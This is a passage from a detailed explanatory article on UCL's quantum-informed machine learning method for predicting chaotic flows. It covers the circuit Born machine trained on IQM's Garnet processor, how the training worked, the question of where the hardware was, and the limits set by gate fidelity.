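# The quantum computing step in UCL's model for predicting chaotic systems: what ran on IQM's 20-qubit processor

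## What the experiment was and the ideas behind it

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a method that uses a neural network and a small quantum circuit to forecast chaotic systems, such as turbulent fluids. The circuit learns a statistical summary of the system once. The neural network then learns to forecast, with a penalty when its predictions depart from that summary. Four researchers at University College London (UCL) developed the method: Maida Wang and Xiao Xue, who contributed equally, Mingyang Gao, and the senior author, Peter Coveney. Their paper appeared in the journal *Science Advances* on 17 April 2026.

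*Quantum-informed machine learning for predicting spatiotemporal chaos with practical quantum advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known weakness of neural networks used to predict chaotic systems. A network trained on records of a turbulent flow can predict the next few moments well, but over a long forecast its output stops resembling the flow. For the hardest test case, the team trained its quantum circuit on a 20-qubit processor made by IQM, a Finnish-German company.

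In an interview for the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026), Coveney said that the team used IQM's hardware through the company's cloud service, while the centre, near Munich, supplied the classical computing. The "weeks" in UCL's press release refers to how long a full simulation of a complex system might take, not how long a classical computer would need for the quantum step.

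### Chaos, and what stays predictable

A chaotic system follows a fixed rule with no randomness in it, and yet a tiny difference at the start grows until a forecast is useless. The logistic map shows this with one line of arithmetic. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. The textbook page LibreTexts' *Sensitive Dependence* applies the same rule to an imaginary insect population, where starting with 12,107 insects in place of 11,107 produces a quite different pattern of outbreaks. Here are two runs that start at 0.100 and 0.101:

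| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.046 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.933 | 0.785 |

By step 10 the first run is near the bottom of the range and the second near the top.

Measuring the starting point much more accurately adds relatively few steps to a useful forecast. In an example from Vanderbilt University's *Sensitivity to initial conditions*, which sets the factor to 3.99 instead of 4, runs from 0.3 and 0.301 stay close for about 10 steps. Moving the second start to 0.3000001, ten thousand times closer, adds only about 14 more. With the factor at 4, the gap doubles at each step on average, so every extra decimal digit of accuracy adds a little over three steps. Physicists express this rate of growth as a Lyapunov time, the time in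 which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. In one of the UCL team's test flows, it is about 500 forecast steps.

The long-run statistics, however, are predictable. In a lecture example, the mathematician Thiffeault spread 20,000 starting values at random over the interval from 0 to 1 and applied the rule 50 times to each. Predicting where any one of them ends up would require knowing its starting value to about 15 decimal places. But the histogram of all 20,000 settles into a U shape with the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). A single very long run follows the same density, spending about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, about 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55.

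Both facts arise because each step stretches the interval, which pulls neighbouring values apart, and then folds it back on itself, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. After enough steps, no recognisable trace of the starting point remains, and the proportions depend only on the rule.

Mathematicians call such a stable long-run distribution an invariant measure. Write T for one step of the rule, A for any set of states, and μ(A) for the share of time that the system spends in A. The measure μ is invariant if

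μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

for every A. Here T⁻¹(A) is the set of all states that land in A one step later. The equation therefore requires the share of probability about to land in A to equal the share in A now. Individual states move, and the overall distribution stays put.

For the logistic map, let A be the upper half of the interval, from 0.5 to 1. The states that land in A on the next step are those between 0.146 and 0.854. They cover 71 per cent of the interval but hold exactly half of the probability, the same as A, because the U-shaped density is low in the middle. An even spread fails this test because it starts with 50 per cent of the probability in A and would have 71 per cent there after one step.

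A rule can have several invariant measures. For instance, the value 0.75 maps to itself, so a system that stays there forever also satisfies the equation. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures*, Wang, Xue and colleagues specify that they mean the physical measure, the one that governs averages over time in a real flow.

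The state of a turbulent fluid is its whole velocity field, which takes thousands of numbers to describe, and its invariant measure is a distribution over entire fields. A small circuit can't represent all of that distribution, so the Q-Prior, the team's name for the distribution that the trained circuit produces, covers a small part of it. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues describe the April version as the simplest member of a family, representing the statistics of single locations but not the joint statistics of two or more.

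### Why long AI forecasts drift or freeze

A full simulation solves the equations of the fluid step by step over a fine grid. *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the April paper, describes a grid of 1,024 × 192 × 192 points for its channel flow, about 38 million in all. An AI model instead trains on snapshots from such a simulation and learns to turn one snapshot into the next. In the UCL work, each channel snapshot is a slice of only 64 × 64 points. Once the simulation has been run, forecasting with the model takes little computation, but the model lacks the equations that kept the simulated flow physically realistic.

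Errors tend to grow in a rollout, a long forecast in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. During training, the network starts every step from a true snapshot, but in a rollout only the first input is true. The second already contains an error, so it differs slightly from anything in the training data, and the network's next error is likely to be larger. After hundreds of steps, the forecast may reach a state that the real system never enters.

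In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues distinguish two problems with forecasts of chaotic systems. Forecasts lose accuracy at each point, which chaos makes unavoidable, and they can drift off the attractor, the set of states that the system settles into. The drift is avoidable, and QIML is an attempt to prevent it. Without the Q-Prior, the team's own network showed both problems. In one test, a pattern of stripes slid slowly out of place, and in the channel flow, the forecast became almost static.

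Ordinary error scores are poor at catching a frozen forecast, and the logistic map shows why. Suppose that the forecast reaches so far ahead that the exact state is unknowable. A forecast stuck at the average value, 0.5, has a mean squared error of 0.125. A forecast that jumps around with exactly the right statistics, but out of step with the truth, has a mean squared error of 0.25. The dead forecast gets the better score. (The UCL network trains one step ahead, where the pull towards the average is much weaker, so this explains why the score fails to flag freezing better than it explains how the network got there.)

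A second score addresses this by comparing the distribution of the predicted values with a reference distribution. The idea does not depend on quantum computing. Wang and colleagues cite DySLIM, an earlier classical method that also uses the invariant measure to stabilise forecasts, but say that estimating the measure from samples can be slow and inaccurate for large systems. QIML uses a quantum circuit to supply the reference distribution.

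### Qubits, measurement and shots

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Physicists call the weights amplitudes and write the state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measurement ends the superposition and gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², so these probabilities must add up to 1. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel one another while the circuit runs.

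Two qubits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with its own amplitude. If every amplitude is 1/2, every outcome has probability 1/4, and the qubits behave like two separate fair coins. If instead 00 and 11 each have amplitude 1/√2 and the other two have amplitude zero, each qubit still gives 0 or 1 with even odds, but the two results always match. Independent coins can't do this, however they are weighted, because the probability of 00 times that of 11 would have to equal the probability of 01 times that of 10. Here the first product is 1/4 and the second is zero. Qubits are entangled when their joint state, like this one, can't be described one qubit at a time.

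In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues call entanglement the essential ingredient. Superposition spreads the circuit's output over many outcomes, but unentangled qubits could do that too. Entanglement correlates the bits within each outcome, unlike independent coin flips. An ordinary program can also produce correlated bits by generating one random bit and copying it, so correlated output alone doesn't show that a quantum computer was necessary.

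A shot is one run of a circuit, ending in one measurement. A shot on two qubits yields a single string, such as 01, so estimating the probabilities of the four possible strings requires repeating the run and counting how often each appears. The UCL team took 20,000 shots in each round of training. In that many shots, an outcome with probability 1/4 turns up about 5,000 times, give or take roughly 60.

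Each added qubit doubles the number of possible strings, because every existing string can now end in 0 or 1. So n qubits have 2ⁿ possible outcomes. The team used ten to fifteen qubits, which gives 1,024 to 32,768 outcomes. But a shot reads each qubit once and gets one bit from it, so n qubits produce only n bits per shot. The 2ⁿ amplitudes determine the probability of each outcome but don't appear in the output. No measurement can extract more than n bits of classical information from n qubits, a proven limit known as Holevo's bound.

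Whatever happens inside the circuit, each measurement of the ten qubits returns only ten bits. Spread over 1,024 possible strings, 20,000 shots give about 20 appearances per string on average, which makes a rather coarse histogram. This limit matters for popular accounts of the work, such as *From Turbulence to Treatments*, in which Highfield, the science director of the Science Museum in London, describes quantum computers as exploring many possible solutions at once. Wang and colleagues respond to Holevo's bound by arguing that they don't need the full list of amplitudes, because a statistical summary is enough to guide the network.

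### Three test systems and four steps

The team tried QIML on three chaotic systems of increasing difficulty. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes a rippling line, represented here by 512 points. One term in the equation amplifies ripples and another damps the finest ones, so the motion is chaotic but stays bounded. Two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow is fluid on a flat square with wrap-around edges, pushed sideways by a steady force that varies across the square as a sine wave. Turbulent channel flow is fluid moving between two walls, which the team simulated in three dimensions and then sampled as two-dimensional slices.

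The slices make the channel flow hard to predict. The fluid as a whole obeys known equations, but no known equation describes a slice by itself, since what happens in it depends on fluid outside it. The channel flow was also the only case in which the team used quantum hardware. For the other two they used an emulator, an ordinary program that calculates what an ideal, error-free quantum computer would output. They say this was because current processors need frequent maintenance and recalibration, which makes long training runs over many datasets difficult.

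The work on each system went through four steps:

1. A numerical solver on a classical computer simulates the system and records snapshots. The team kept 80 per cent of these for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.
2. The team trains the quantum generator, a circuit with adjustable gates, until the strings it produces match the chosen statistics of the snapshots. The resulting distribution is the Q-Prior.
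3. The classical predictor, a neural network on a graphics processor, learns to turn each snapshot into the next. Its training score includes a penalty for straying from the Q-Prior.
4. The trained predictor makes the forecast by rollout.

Only step 2 uses a quantum processor, and only once. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that "the classical predictor does the heavy lifting on a GPU".

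The Q-Prior and the predictor learn from the same simulation data, so the quantum step adds no new observations of the fluid. It also adds no laws of physics, although Highfield calls the Q-Prior a "physics cheat sheet". The penalty in step 3 compares two distributions and contains no equation of motion. It discourages forecasts with the wrong mix of velocities, but a forecast could satisfy it and still violate, say, the conservation of mass.

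## Which quantum computer was used, and where it was

The published hardware results came mainly from Garnet, IQM's 20-qubit superconducting processor, which the team used through IQM's cloud service. The Garnet available to cloud customers was in Finland when IQM began offering it in 2024. Many readers of the April 2026 news thought the machine was at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Garching, near Munich. LRZ supplied the classical computing and also has its own IQM quantum computers, one of which may have played a small part in the work.

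### When the runs took place

*Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Xue and Coveney, 2025), the first version of the team's preprint, was posted in July 2025. It compared two sets of channel-flow forecasts, one using a Q-Prior from the emulator and the other using a Q-Prior from an IQM device. The hardware runs behind those results therefore took place at least nine months before the journal article appeared.

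The July 2025 version and the published paper describe the same hardware arrangement, which uses qubits 1 to 10 of Garnet. The team may have added runs while the paper was under review, but the clearest additions are classical. Mingyang Gao, who was not an author of the first version, ran the competing machine-learning models and prepared the comparison with them. In the July version, the team wrote of improvements "even without achieving full quantum advantage", but the published paper has "practical quantum advantage" in its title.

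### What "linked to" meant

UCL's press release described a 20-qubit IQM computer "linked to" conventional supercomputing resources at LRZ, and trade publications repeated the phrase, including Lab News in *Research claims quantum boost for computer efficiency*. The experiment needed a link of some kind, and the phrase could equally describe a connection within one building or over the internet.

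In each round of training the quantum generator, the quantum processor ran the circuit and returned strings of bits. Graphics processors in BEAST, a cluster at LRZ, then compared those strings with the simulation data and calculated new gate settings for the next round. Wang and colleagues write that the classical calculations and the quantum hardware synchronised at every iteration.

This exchange involves very little data. A batch of 20,000 shots on ten qubits produces 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which an ordinary internet connection between two countries can carry in a fraction of a second. The quantum processor therefore did not need to be near the graphics processors. Waiting for a turn on a shared quantum computer can take far longer than sending the data. The link was no longer needed once the generator had finished training.

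The acknowledgements in the latest version of the preprint match this division of labour. Wang and colleagues thank IQM for access to superconducting quantum processors, and LRZ for access to BEAST, which they used for training classical models and for "quantum circuit simulations". LRZ's computers therefore ran the emulator, so for the two simpler test systems, even the step that the team calls quantum took place on conventional hardware in Garching. The team doesn't thank LRZ for a quantum processor. This is weak evidence by itself that LRZ didn't supply one, since the team would probably have mentioned it.

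### Garnet and the IQM cloud

IQM Resonance is IQM's cloud service, which runs circuits that customers send over the internet and returns the measured bit strings. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2024 that IQM had launched the service that March, with quantum computers in its data centres in Espoo, Finland, and in Munich. It offered two systems, Garnet and the six-qubit Deneb, at prices starting from $0.50 per second.

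Amazon began selling time on Garnet through Braket, its quantum cloud service, in May 2024. In the announcement, Becker, Chen and Haeberlein, who worked for Amazon and IQM, said the processor was in Finland. This is the most specific statement about Garnet's location, so Finland is the best estimate for where the UCL runs took place. But the announcement is about a year older than the preprint, and IQM could have moved or duplicated the machine in the meantime.

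The name "Garnet" is ambiguous. IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can't Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026), an article on the UCL collaboration, calls Garnet and Sirius "chip architectures", which suggests that IQM can build more than one of each. In the supplement to their preprint, Wang and colleagues caption a set of photographs "IQM Radiance 20 quantum computer (Garnet)". Radiance is a range that IQM designed for installation in supercomputing centres, and LRZ is one of its customers. IQM supplied the photographs as representative images, so they don't identify the machine that the team used. The name "Garnet" in the paper is therefore good evidence of the type of chip, but weaker evidence of where the machine was.

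A cloud machine in Munich would not have been LRZ's either. IQM's data centre there belongs to the company, while LRZ is a public institution with its own hardware, which users access through the Munich Quantum Portal.

### Two accounts from June 2026

In an interview that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre published on 11 June 2026, Coveney said the team reached IQM's hardware through a cloud service, IQM Resonance. He was answering a question about whether QIML would work on other kinds of quantum hardware.

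In an article published on 22 June, IQM gave a slightly different history. It said that the IQM device at LRZ had problems "at certain points during the work", and that the team was able to switch to the company's cloud service and continue.

Coveney's account is more direct, because he led the work and was speaking about this particular project. He was also speaking to LRZ, which would have had good reason to publicise the use of its own quantum computer if the results had come from there. Emilia Stuart, a marketing manager at IQM, wrote the company's article. She quotes the researchers at length, but the sentence about LRZ's device is her own summary, and it makes the cloud service look good. Even so, the report of trouble at LRZ is credible, because a manufacturer has little to gain from inventing a fault in a machine it sold.

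The two accounts are consistent if Coveney meant the runs behind the published results and Stuart meant the whole collaboration. "Shift" implies that the team had at least tried, or planned, to use the device at LRZ. It might have run early trials there and discarded the data or kept some of it. Either would be consistent with Wang and colleagues' statement that the hardware experiments were "mainly" on Garnet. The word "mainly" at least partly reflects the team's use of Sirius, a 16-qubit chip that it tried first and found less suitable. Whether it also reflects runs on LRZ's machine is unknown. A dated list of the runs, naming the individual machine used for each, would show whether it does.

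Which quantum computer was used, and where it was, matters little to the science. Coveney told LRZ that the circuit uses only standard operations and could run on other types of quantum computer, including those that use trapped ions or neutral atoms. The machine's location does not affect the result, though the precision of the measurements and the error rate of the two-qubit gates do.

### The quantum computers at LRZ

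LRZ has installed two hybrid quantum computers with IQM, which work together with a conventional supercomputer. The first had a 20-qubit processor. According to an announcement reposted by TechPowerUp, it launched in the summer of 2024 and European researchers would get access from spring 2025, a few months before the UCL preprint. It had the same manufacturer and number of qubits as the cloud-based Garnet, so a reader who knew about it could reasonably have assumed that "a 20-qubit IQM computer" meant the LRZ machine. The LRZ machine is also the most likely candidate for the device that caused problems.

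The second is Euro-Q-Exa, which has 54 qubits. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European body that buys supercomputers jointly with member states, announced the computer's inauguration on 12 February 2026. By then the team's hardware results had been public for about seven months, so Euro-Q-Exa can't have produced them.

LRZ's *First European quantum computer for Germany* puts the public funding for Euro-Q-Exa, including its operation and later additions, at €25 million, of which €10 million comes from the European Union, €12 million from the German research ministry and €3 million from Bavaria. LRZ planned to add a 150-qubit system by the end of 2026, but in the same announcement Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission gave the date as early 2027. LRZ mentions that researchers can now continue on one IQM machine while the other is under maintenance. In the first half of 2025 there was no second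 machine to switch to, which is consistent with IQM's account that the team moved to the cloud.

| IQM machine | Qubits | Location | Part in the UCL group's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnet, through the cloud | 20 | Finland, as of 2024 | Main source of the hardware results for channel flow |
| Sirius | 16 | Not stated | Early trials |
| LRZ's first hybrid system | 20 | Garching | Unclear; probably the device that had problems |
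| Euro-Q-Exa | 54 | Garching | Separate study of a protein receptor |

### The protein study that did use a machine at LRZ

The study in the last row of the table is a second source of confusion because it also came from Coveney's group, also combined an IQM quantum computer with classical computing at LRZ, and became public only a month before the turbulence paper. Highfield reports that UCL and its European partners presented it on 16 March 2026 at an NVIDIA conference in San Jose. His article and the LRZ interview each cover both projects.

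Its subject was a G-protein-coupled receptor, a protein that sits in a cell's membrane and passes signals into the cell. About a third of approved drugs act on these receptors. The full model contains more than a million atoms, far too many for a detailed quantum-mechanical calculation, so the researchers divided it into nested regions. They used classical physics for most of the atoms. For the region where water reacts with the protein chain and cuts it in two, they used an approximate quantum-mechanical method on ordinary computers. They used Euro-Q-Exa only for the core of that region, about six to eight atoms, to treat its electrons more accurately.

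The quantum computer sampled more than a million possible arrangements of those electrons, and up to 1,200 graphics processors then took around an hour to work out the energies. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the results were very close to those obtained without the quantum computer. He saw the gain as one of scale, because the combined models were larger than those researchers had studied with conventional computers alone.

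Euro-Q-Exa is connected to BEAST, so the protein study used an IQM machine linked to classical computers at the same centre. That study used the quantum computer to model electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, whereas the QIML turbulence study used one to learn statistics from a classical fluid.

### Funding and IQM's interest

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues list grants to Coveney from the European Commission and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and an award of computing time at two American national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne. Lab News names UCL and the research council as the funders, "with support from" IQM and LRZ. Wang and colleagues list no grant from IQM. They acknowledge the company for access to its processors, but don't state whether UCL paid for it. In IQM's article, Coveney said that access on this scale is hard to get and often costs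 a lot of money, which suggests that UCL got favourable terms but doesn't establish it.

The authors declare no competing interests. All four give university affiliations, and none lists a post at IQM. The declaration covers only their own positions and finances, and IQM did have a stake in the work. It is a Nasdaq-listed company that sells quantum computers to research centres and time on its own machines through Resonance. A paper in which a noisy 20-qubit processor proves useful helps it sell both, and in an article about the UCL work the company argues that customers needn't wait for error-corrected machines. In the same article, Coveney calls IQM the most interesting of the manufacturers his group deals with.

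The researchers and IQM agree on which chip was used, and none of this gives much reason to doubt them. But it is a reason to judge the usefulness of the quantum step by the paper's data and to treat IQM's article as promotion. The team has published its training code and its datasets for all three test systems, so other researchers can repeat the emulated and classical parts of the work without IQM.

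## What the quantum processor calculated

The quantum processor drew random samples, each a string of bits, from an adjustable circuit. After each batch, a classical computer compared the samples with data from the simulated channel flow and changed the circuit's settings so that the next batch would match the data more closely. After training, the frequencies of the different strings formed the Q-Prior. The processor did not simulate the fluid, solve its equations or make any forecasts.

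Wang and colleagues start every run with all the qubits at 0 and load no data into them. The flow influences the processor only through the circuit's settings, a list of about 240 angles that a classical computer works out. This avoids a common problem in quantum machine learning, where loading a large dataset into a quantum state can take more effort than the quantum step saves.

### The circuit

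The circuit contains two kinds of gate. One kind, the rotation gate, acts on a single qubit and changes its two amplitudes by an amount that depends on an angle. When the qubit starts in state 0, the rotation Ry(θ) gives the outcome 0 an amplitude of cos(θ/2) and the outcome 1 an amplitude of sin(θ/2). At θ = 90° the two outcomes are equally likely, and at 180° measuring the qubit is certain to give 1. Two other rotations, Rx and Rz, turn the qubit about different axes and can make its amplitudes complex.

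The controlled-Z gate, or CZ, acts on two qubits. It reverses the sign of the amplitude wherever both qubits are 1 and leaves the other amplitudes unchanged. A measurement straight after a CZ gate wouldn't reveal the change, because squaring an amplitude removes its sign. But later rotations add and subtract amplitudes, so a reversed sign affects which ones cancel. CZ gates have no angle to adjust. They entangle the qubits, and without them each of the ten qubits would give 0 or 1 with its own probability, independently of the others.

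In the supplement to their preprint, Wang and colleagues arrange these gates in three to eight layers. Each layer applies Ry, Rz and Rx to every qubit, with a separate angle for each, and then applies CZ gates to neighbouring pairs. The Garnet circuit had ten qubits and about 240 angles. Eight layers would give exactly that number:

10 qubits × 3 rotations × 8 layers = 240 angles

The eight-layer figure is inferred from the total, but it falls within the team's range, and the same rule reproduces the counts for the two simpler systems. The rule fails only for the 15-qubit circuit that the team emulated for the channel flow.

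| System | Device | Qubits | Layers | Qubits × 3 × layers | Reported angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Emulator | 10 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Kolmogorov flow | Emulator | 10 | 6 | 180 | 180 |
| Channel flow | Garnet | 10 | 8 (inferred) | 240 | 240 |
| Channel flow | Emulator | 15 | 6 | 270 | 240 in one place, 300 in another |

Ten qubits in a row have nine neighbouring pairs, so eight layers contain 72 CZ gates. Adding the 240 rotations gives 312 gates, close to the 300 the team reports.

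Some of the 240 angles are redundant. A rotation about the z axis can move from one side of a CZ gate to the other without changing the result, so part of each layer's rotation could be assigned to the next layer instead. The circuit therefore has at most 150 independent settings.

The probability that the circuit produces a particular string x is

p(x) = |⟨x|U(θ)|0⟩|²

Here |0⟩ is the starting state, with every qubit at 0. U(θ) is the whole circuit, with θ now standing for the full list of angles, and ⟨x| picks out the amplitude of the string x. Squaring the size of that amplitude gives the probability p(x). This step is called the Born rule, which is why the quantum generator is called a quantum circuit Born machine. The team estimates p(x) by counting how often the processor returns x.

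### A two-qubit example

For example, fluid in a channel moves slowly near the walls, so the speeds at four places in a line from one wall to the other might be 1, 4, 4 and 1. Dividing each speed by the total, 10, gives the shares 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can stand for the four places in order, and the generator has to produce them in those proportions.

One suitable circuit rotates both qubits by 90° with Ry, applies a CZ gate, and then rotates the second qubit again by an adjustable angle φ. With φ = 36.9°, the amplitudes develop like this:

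| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both qubits rotated by 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the CZ gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second qubit rotated by φ | 0.316 | 0.632 | 0.632 | −0.316 |
| Probability (amplitude squared) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Without the CZ gate, the same rotations would give probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The second qubit would be 1 in four out of five measurements regardless of the first qubit's value, which would put fast fluid against one of the walls.

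Each of the two middle places has probability (1 + sin φ)/4, and each of the two outer places has (1 − sin φ)/4. Training this circuit means finding the angle at which sin φ = 0.6. This equation for one angle can be solved directly, but there is no such direct method for 240 angles and 1,024 strings, so a classical program called an optimiser searches for good values step by step.

### Scoring the samples

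The optimiser needs a score for how much the circuit's samples differ from the data. The team used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples without needing a formula for either distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two strings are. The score, or loss, is

L = (average k between pairs of data samples) + (average k between pairs of circuit samples) − 2 × (average k between a data sample and a circuit sample)

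If both sets come from the same distribution, pairs taken across the sets are on average as similar as pairs within either set, so the terms cancel. Wang and colleagues specify a "characteristic" kernel, so the loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With a finite number of samples, the calculated loss fluctuates slightly around its true value.

The simplest kernel equals 1 when two strings are identical and 0 when they differ, so each average is the chance that two samples match. In the channel example, two data samples match with probability 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.34. If training starts at φ = 0, where all four strings are equally likely, a circuit sample matches either another circuit sample or a data sample with probability 0.25. The loss is then 0.34 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09.

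For this circuit and kernel, the loss works out as (0.6 − sin φ)²/4. At φ = 0 it has a slope of −0.3 per radian, so increasing φ reduces it. A basic optimiser changes φ by an amount proportional to the slope and repeats. With the simplest choice, a change in radians equal to the slope, the first three rounds give:

| Round | φ | Probability of each middle place | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0.250 | 0.090 |
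| 1 | 17.2° | 0.324 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 25.5° | 0.358 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 29.9° | 0.375 | 0.003 |
| Target | 36.9° | 0.400 | 0 |

A smoother kernel also gives a lower loss when the circuit's output is close to the data, even if it doesn't match. If all the data fell in the first place, the match-or-nothing kernel would give a loss of 2 both for a circuit that always gave the second place and for one that always gave the fourth. A kernel that equals 1/2 for adjacent places would give losses of 1 and 2, so the optimiser could use the loss to distinguish the closer circuit.

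### One round of training

On Garnet, a training round (the team calls it an epoch) had five steps:

1. The classical computer sent the current angles to the processor. The first set was random.
2. IQM's compiler translated the circuit into operations that the chip can perform. Garnet then set the ten qubits to 0, applied the gates and measured the qubits, 20,000 times over.
3. Software corrected the counts for readout errors.
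4. The classical computer drew a batch of samples from the flow data and calculated the loss.
5. The optimiser chose new angles for the next round.

Wang and colleagues report that this training took 50 rounds, with an exchange of data in each. In IQM's article, Maida Wang calls it "a one-time, offline training", where "one-time" refers to all the rounds together, not a single run of the circuit. Training the forecasting network afterwards needs no quantum runs. In some other hybrid methods, the circuit is part of the network's own training loop, so the network has to wait for quantum hardware repeatedly.

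In the supplement, Wang and colleagues list 20,000 shots as the maximum for one circuit on both of the IQM chips they tried, with up to 500 circuits per batch. They probably did not fine-tune the number of shots.

It's less clear how many circuits the team ran per round. A single run shows how well the current angles perform, but not whether to raise or lower each one. The standard way to measure the slope for each angle on quantum hardware is to run the circuit twice more, once with that angle 90° higher and once with it 90° lower, and halve the difference between the results. For 240 angles, this takes 480 runs, or 9.6 million shots, per round. Those runs would fit in one batch of 500 circuits, and 50 rounds would take 480 million shots. With only one circuit per round, 50 rounds would take 1 million shots.

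The description of 20,000 shots per epoch suggests the smaller total, but the optimisers the team names would not have worked well with so few runs. Adam and L-BFGS both need a slope for every angle. COBYLA doesn't need slopes, but with 240 angles it normally needs 241 runs to get started. In the supplement, the team wrongly lists BFGS among the methods that don't need slopes.

One possible explanation is that the slopes came from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues write that they evaluated gradients (the full sets of slopes) classically, which could mean either that the classical computer calculated the slopes from Garnet's samples or that an emulator of the same circuit supplied them. In the supplement, they mention simulator-based gradients "during pre-training", which suggests that at least some training began on an emulator. If the Garnet runs started from angles already tuned on an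 emulator, or followed slopes that it provided, the quantum processor did less of the learning than the five steps suggest.

### Correcting misread qubits

Superconducting qubits sometimes give the wrong answer when measured, for example when a qubit in state 1 reads as 0. If each qubit reads correctly 97 per cent of the time, only about 74 per cent of ten-bit strings are entirely correct.

The team corrected for readout errors using M3 (matrix-free measurement mitigation). This method measures how often the device misreads known states, then uses those error rates to adjust the counts. Suppose the device misreads a qubit's true 0 as 1 in 2 per cent of cases and its true 1 as 0 in 4 per cent. If 10,200 of 20,000 shots read 0, the best estimate of the true number of 0s is 10,000, because 98 per cent of 10,000 plus 4 per cent of the other 10,000 is 10,200.

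For ten qubits, a complete table of which strings turn into which others would have 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million. M3 avoids building and inverting that table by working only with the strings that appeared. It corrects the overall counts but can't identify which shots were wrong or undo errors that occurred while the circuit was running.

### Why the team moved from Sirius to Garnet

Training converged poorly on Sirius, the chip that the team tried first. Wang and colleagues blame the chip's fidelity and the limited connections between its qubits, as well as the sensitivity of finely divided distributions to noise. Fidelity measures how closely a gate's effect matches the intended one. The team's specifications for the two chips are:

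| Property | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 16 | 20 |
| Layout | Star | Crystal (a grid) |
| Median fidelity of a rotation | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Median fidelity of a CZ gate | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Median fidelity of a pair of "move" operations | 98.96% | Not listed |
| Median T1 | 29.33 μs | 38.96 μs |
| Median T2 (Ramsey) | 23.30 μs | 7.78 μs |
| Median T2 (echo) | 30.20 μs | 16.95 μs |

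T1 is roughly how long a qubit stays in state 1 before decaying to 0, and T2 is how long a superposition keeps the relation between its amplitudes. Sirius has the longer T2 by both methods of measurement, while Garnet's main advantage is in its CZ gates.

A difference of one percentage point matters because the circuit has so many of these gates. As a rough estimate, treat the fidelity as the chance that a gate works, and assume that every CZ gate performs at the median, that errors are independent, and that both chips run the same 72 gates. The chance of a run with no CZ error is then

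Sirius: 0.9827⁷² ≈ 0.28

Garnet: 0.9929⁷² ≈ 0.60

So about 28 per cent of runs on Sirius would be free of CZ errors, compared with about 60 per cent on Garnet. (The nine CZ gates in the last layer come just before the measurement, so they can't affect the ideal frequencies. Leaving them out raises the figures to 33 and 64 per cent.)

The real gap was probably larger. In a star layout, the qubits interact through a shared central component, so the chip has to move a qubit's state to it and back. If the compiler shared these moves as efficiently as possible between neighbouring pairs, the 72 gates would need 40 pairs of moves, and the figure for Sirius would fall to about 19 per cent. With a separate pair of moves for each gate, it would fall to about 13 per cent. Garnet could also need extra gates if the compiler had to swap qubits that weren't next to each other.

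Rotation errors would affect both chips equally. If the compiler merged the three rotations on each qubit in each layer into one operation, these errors would reduce the share of error-free runs by about 8 per cent, to about 55 per cent on Garnet. Readout errors and the decay of idle qubits would reduce that share further.

A run with an error still returns a string, which may be a reasonable one. As a pessimistic illustration, suppose that every run with a CZ error returned a completely random string, and apply the 72-gate error rates to the two-qubit example. The target probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 would become about 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16 on Garnet. On Sirius they would become about 0.21, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.21, which is much closer to an even spread. Training on the hardware can't remove random errors, but it can compensate for consistent faults, such as a gate that always rotates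 a little too far, because the optimiser uses samples that reflect their effect.

The team also varied the size of the circuit on IQM's hardware, from 4 to 15 qubits and from 2 to 12 layers. Adding qubits or layers increased the total error and made the samples worse. A circuit with 15 qubits and 12 layers has 168 CZ gates, and by the same rough estimate, only about 30 per cent of its runs on Garnet would avoid a CZ error.

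This limits how far the method can scale on current hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 points would require 30 to 50 qubits, 50 to 100 layers and two-qubit gates with a fidelity above 99.9 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the smallest of those circuits would run without a two-qubit error about 23 per cent of the time, and the largest less than 1 per cent of the time. The larger circuits would therefore require much better gates or error correction.

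### Other changes that made the training work

When the team changed chips, it also reduced the number of histogram bins from 1,024 to 256. An average bin therefore receives about 78 of the 20,000 shots instead of about 20, which lowers the random error in its count from about 23 per cent to about 11 per cent. Ignoring the last two bits of each ten-bit string would reduce the number of bins to 256, though the team may have used another method.

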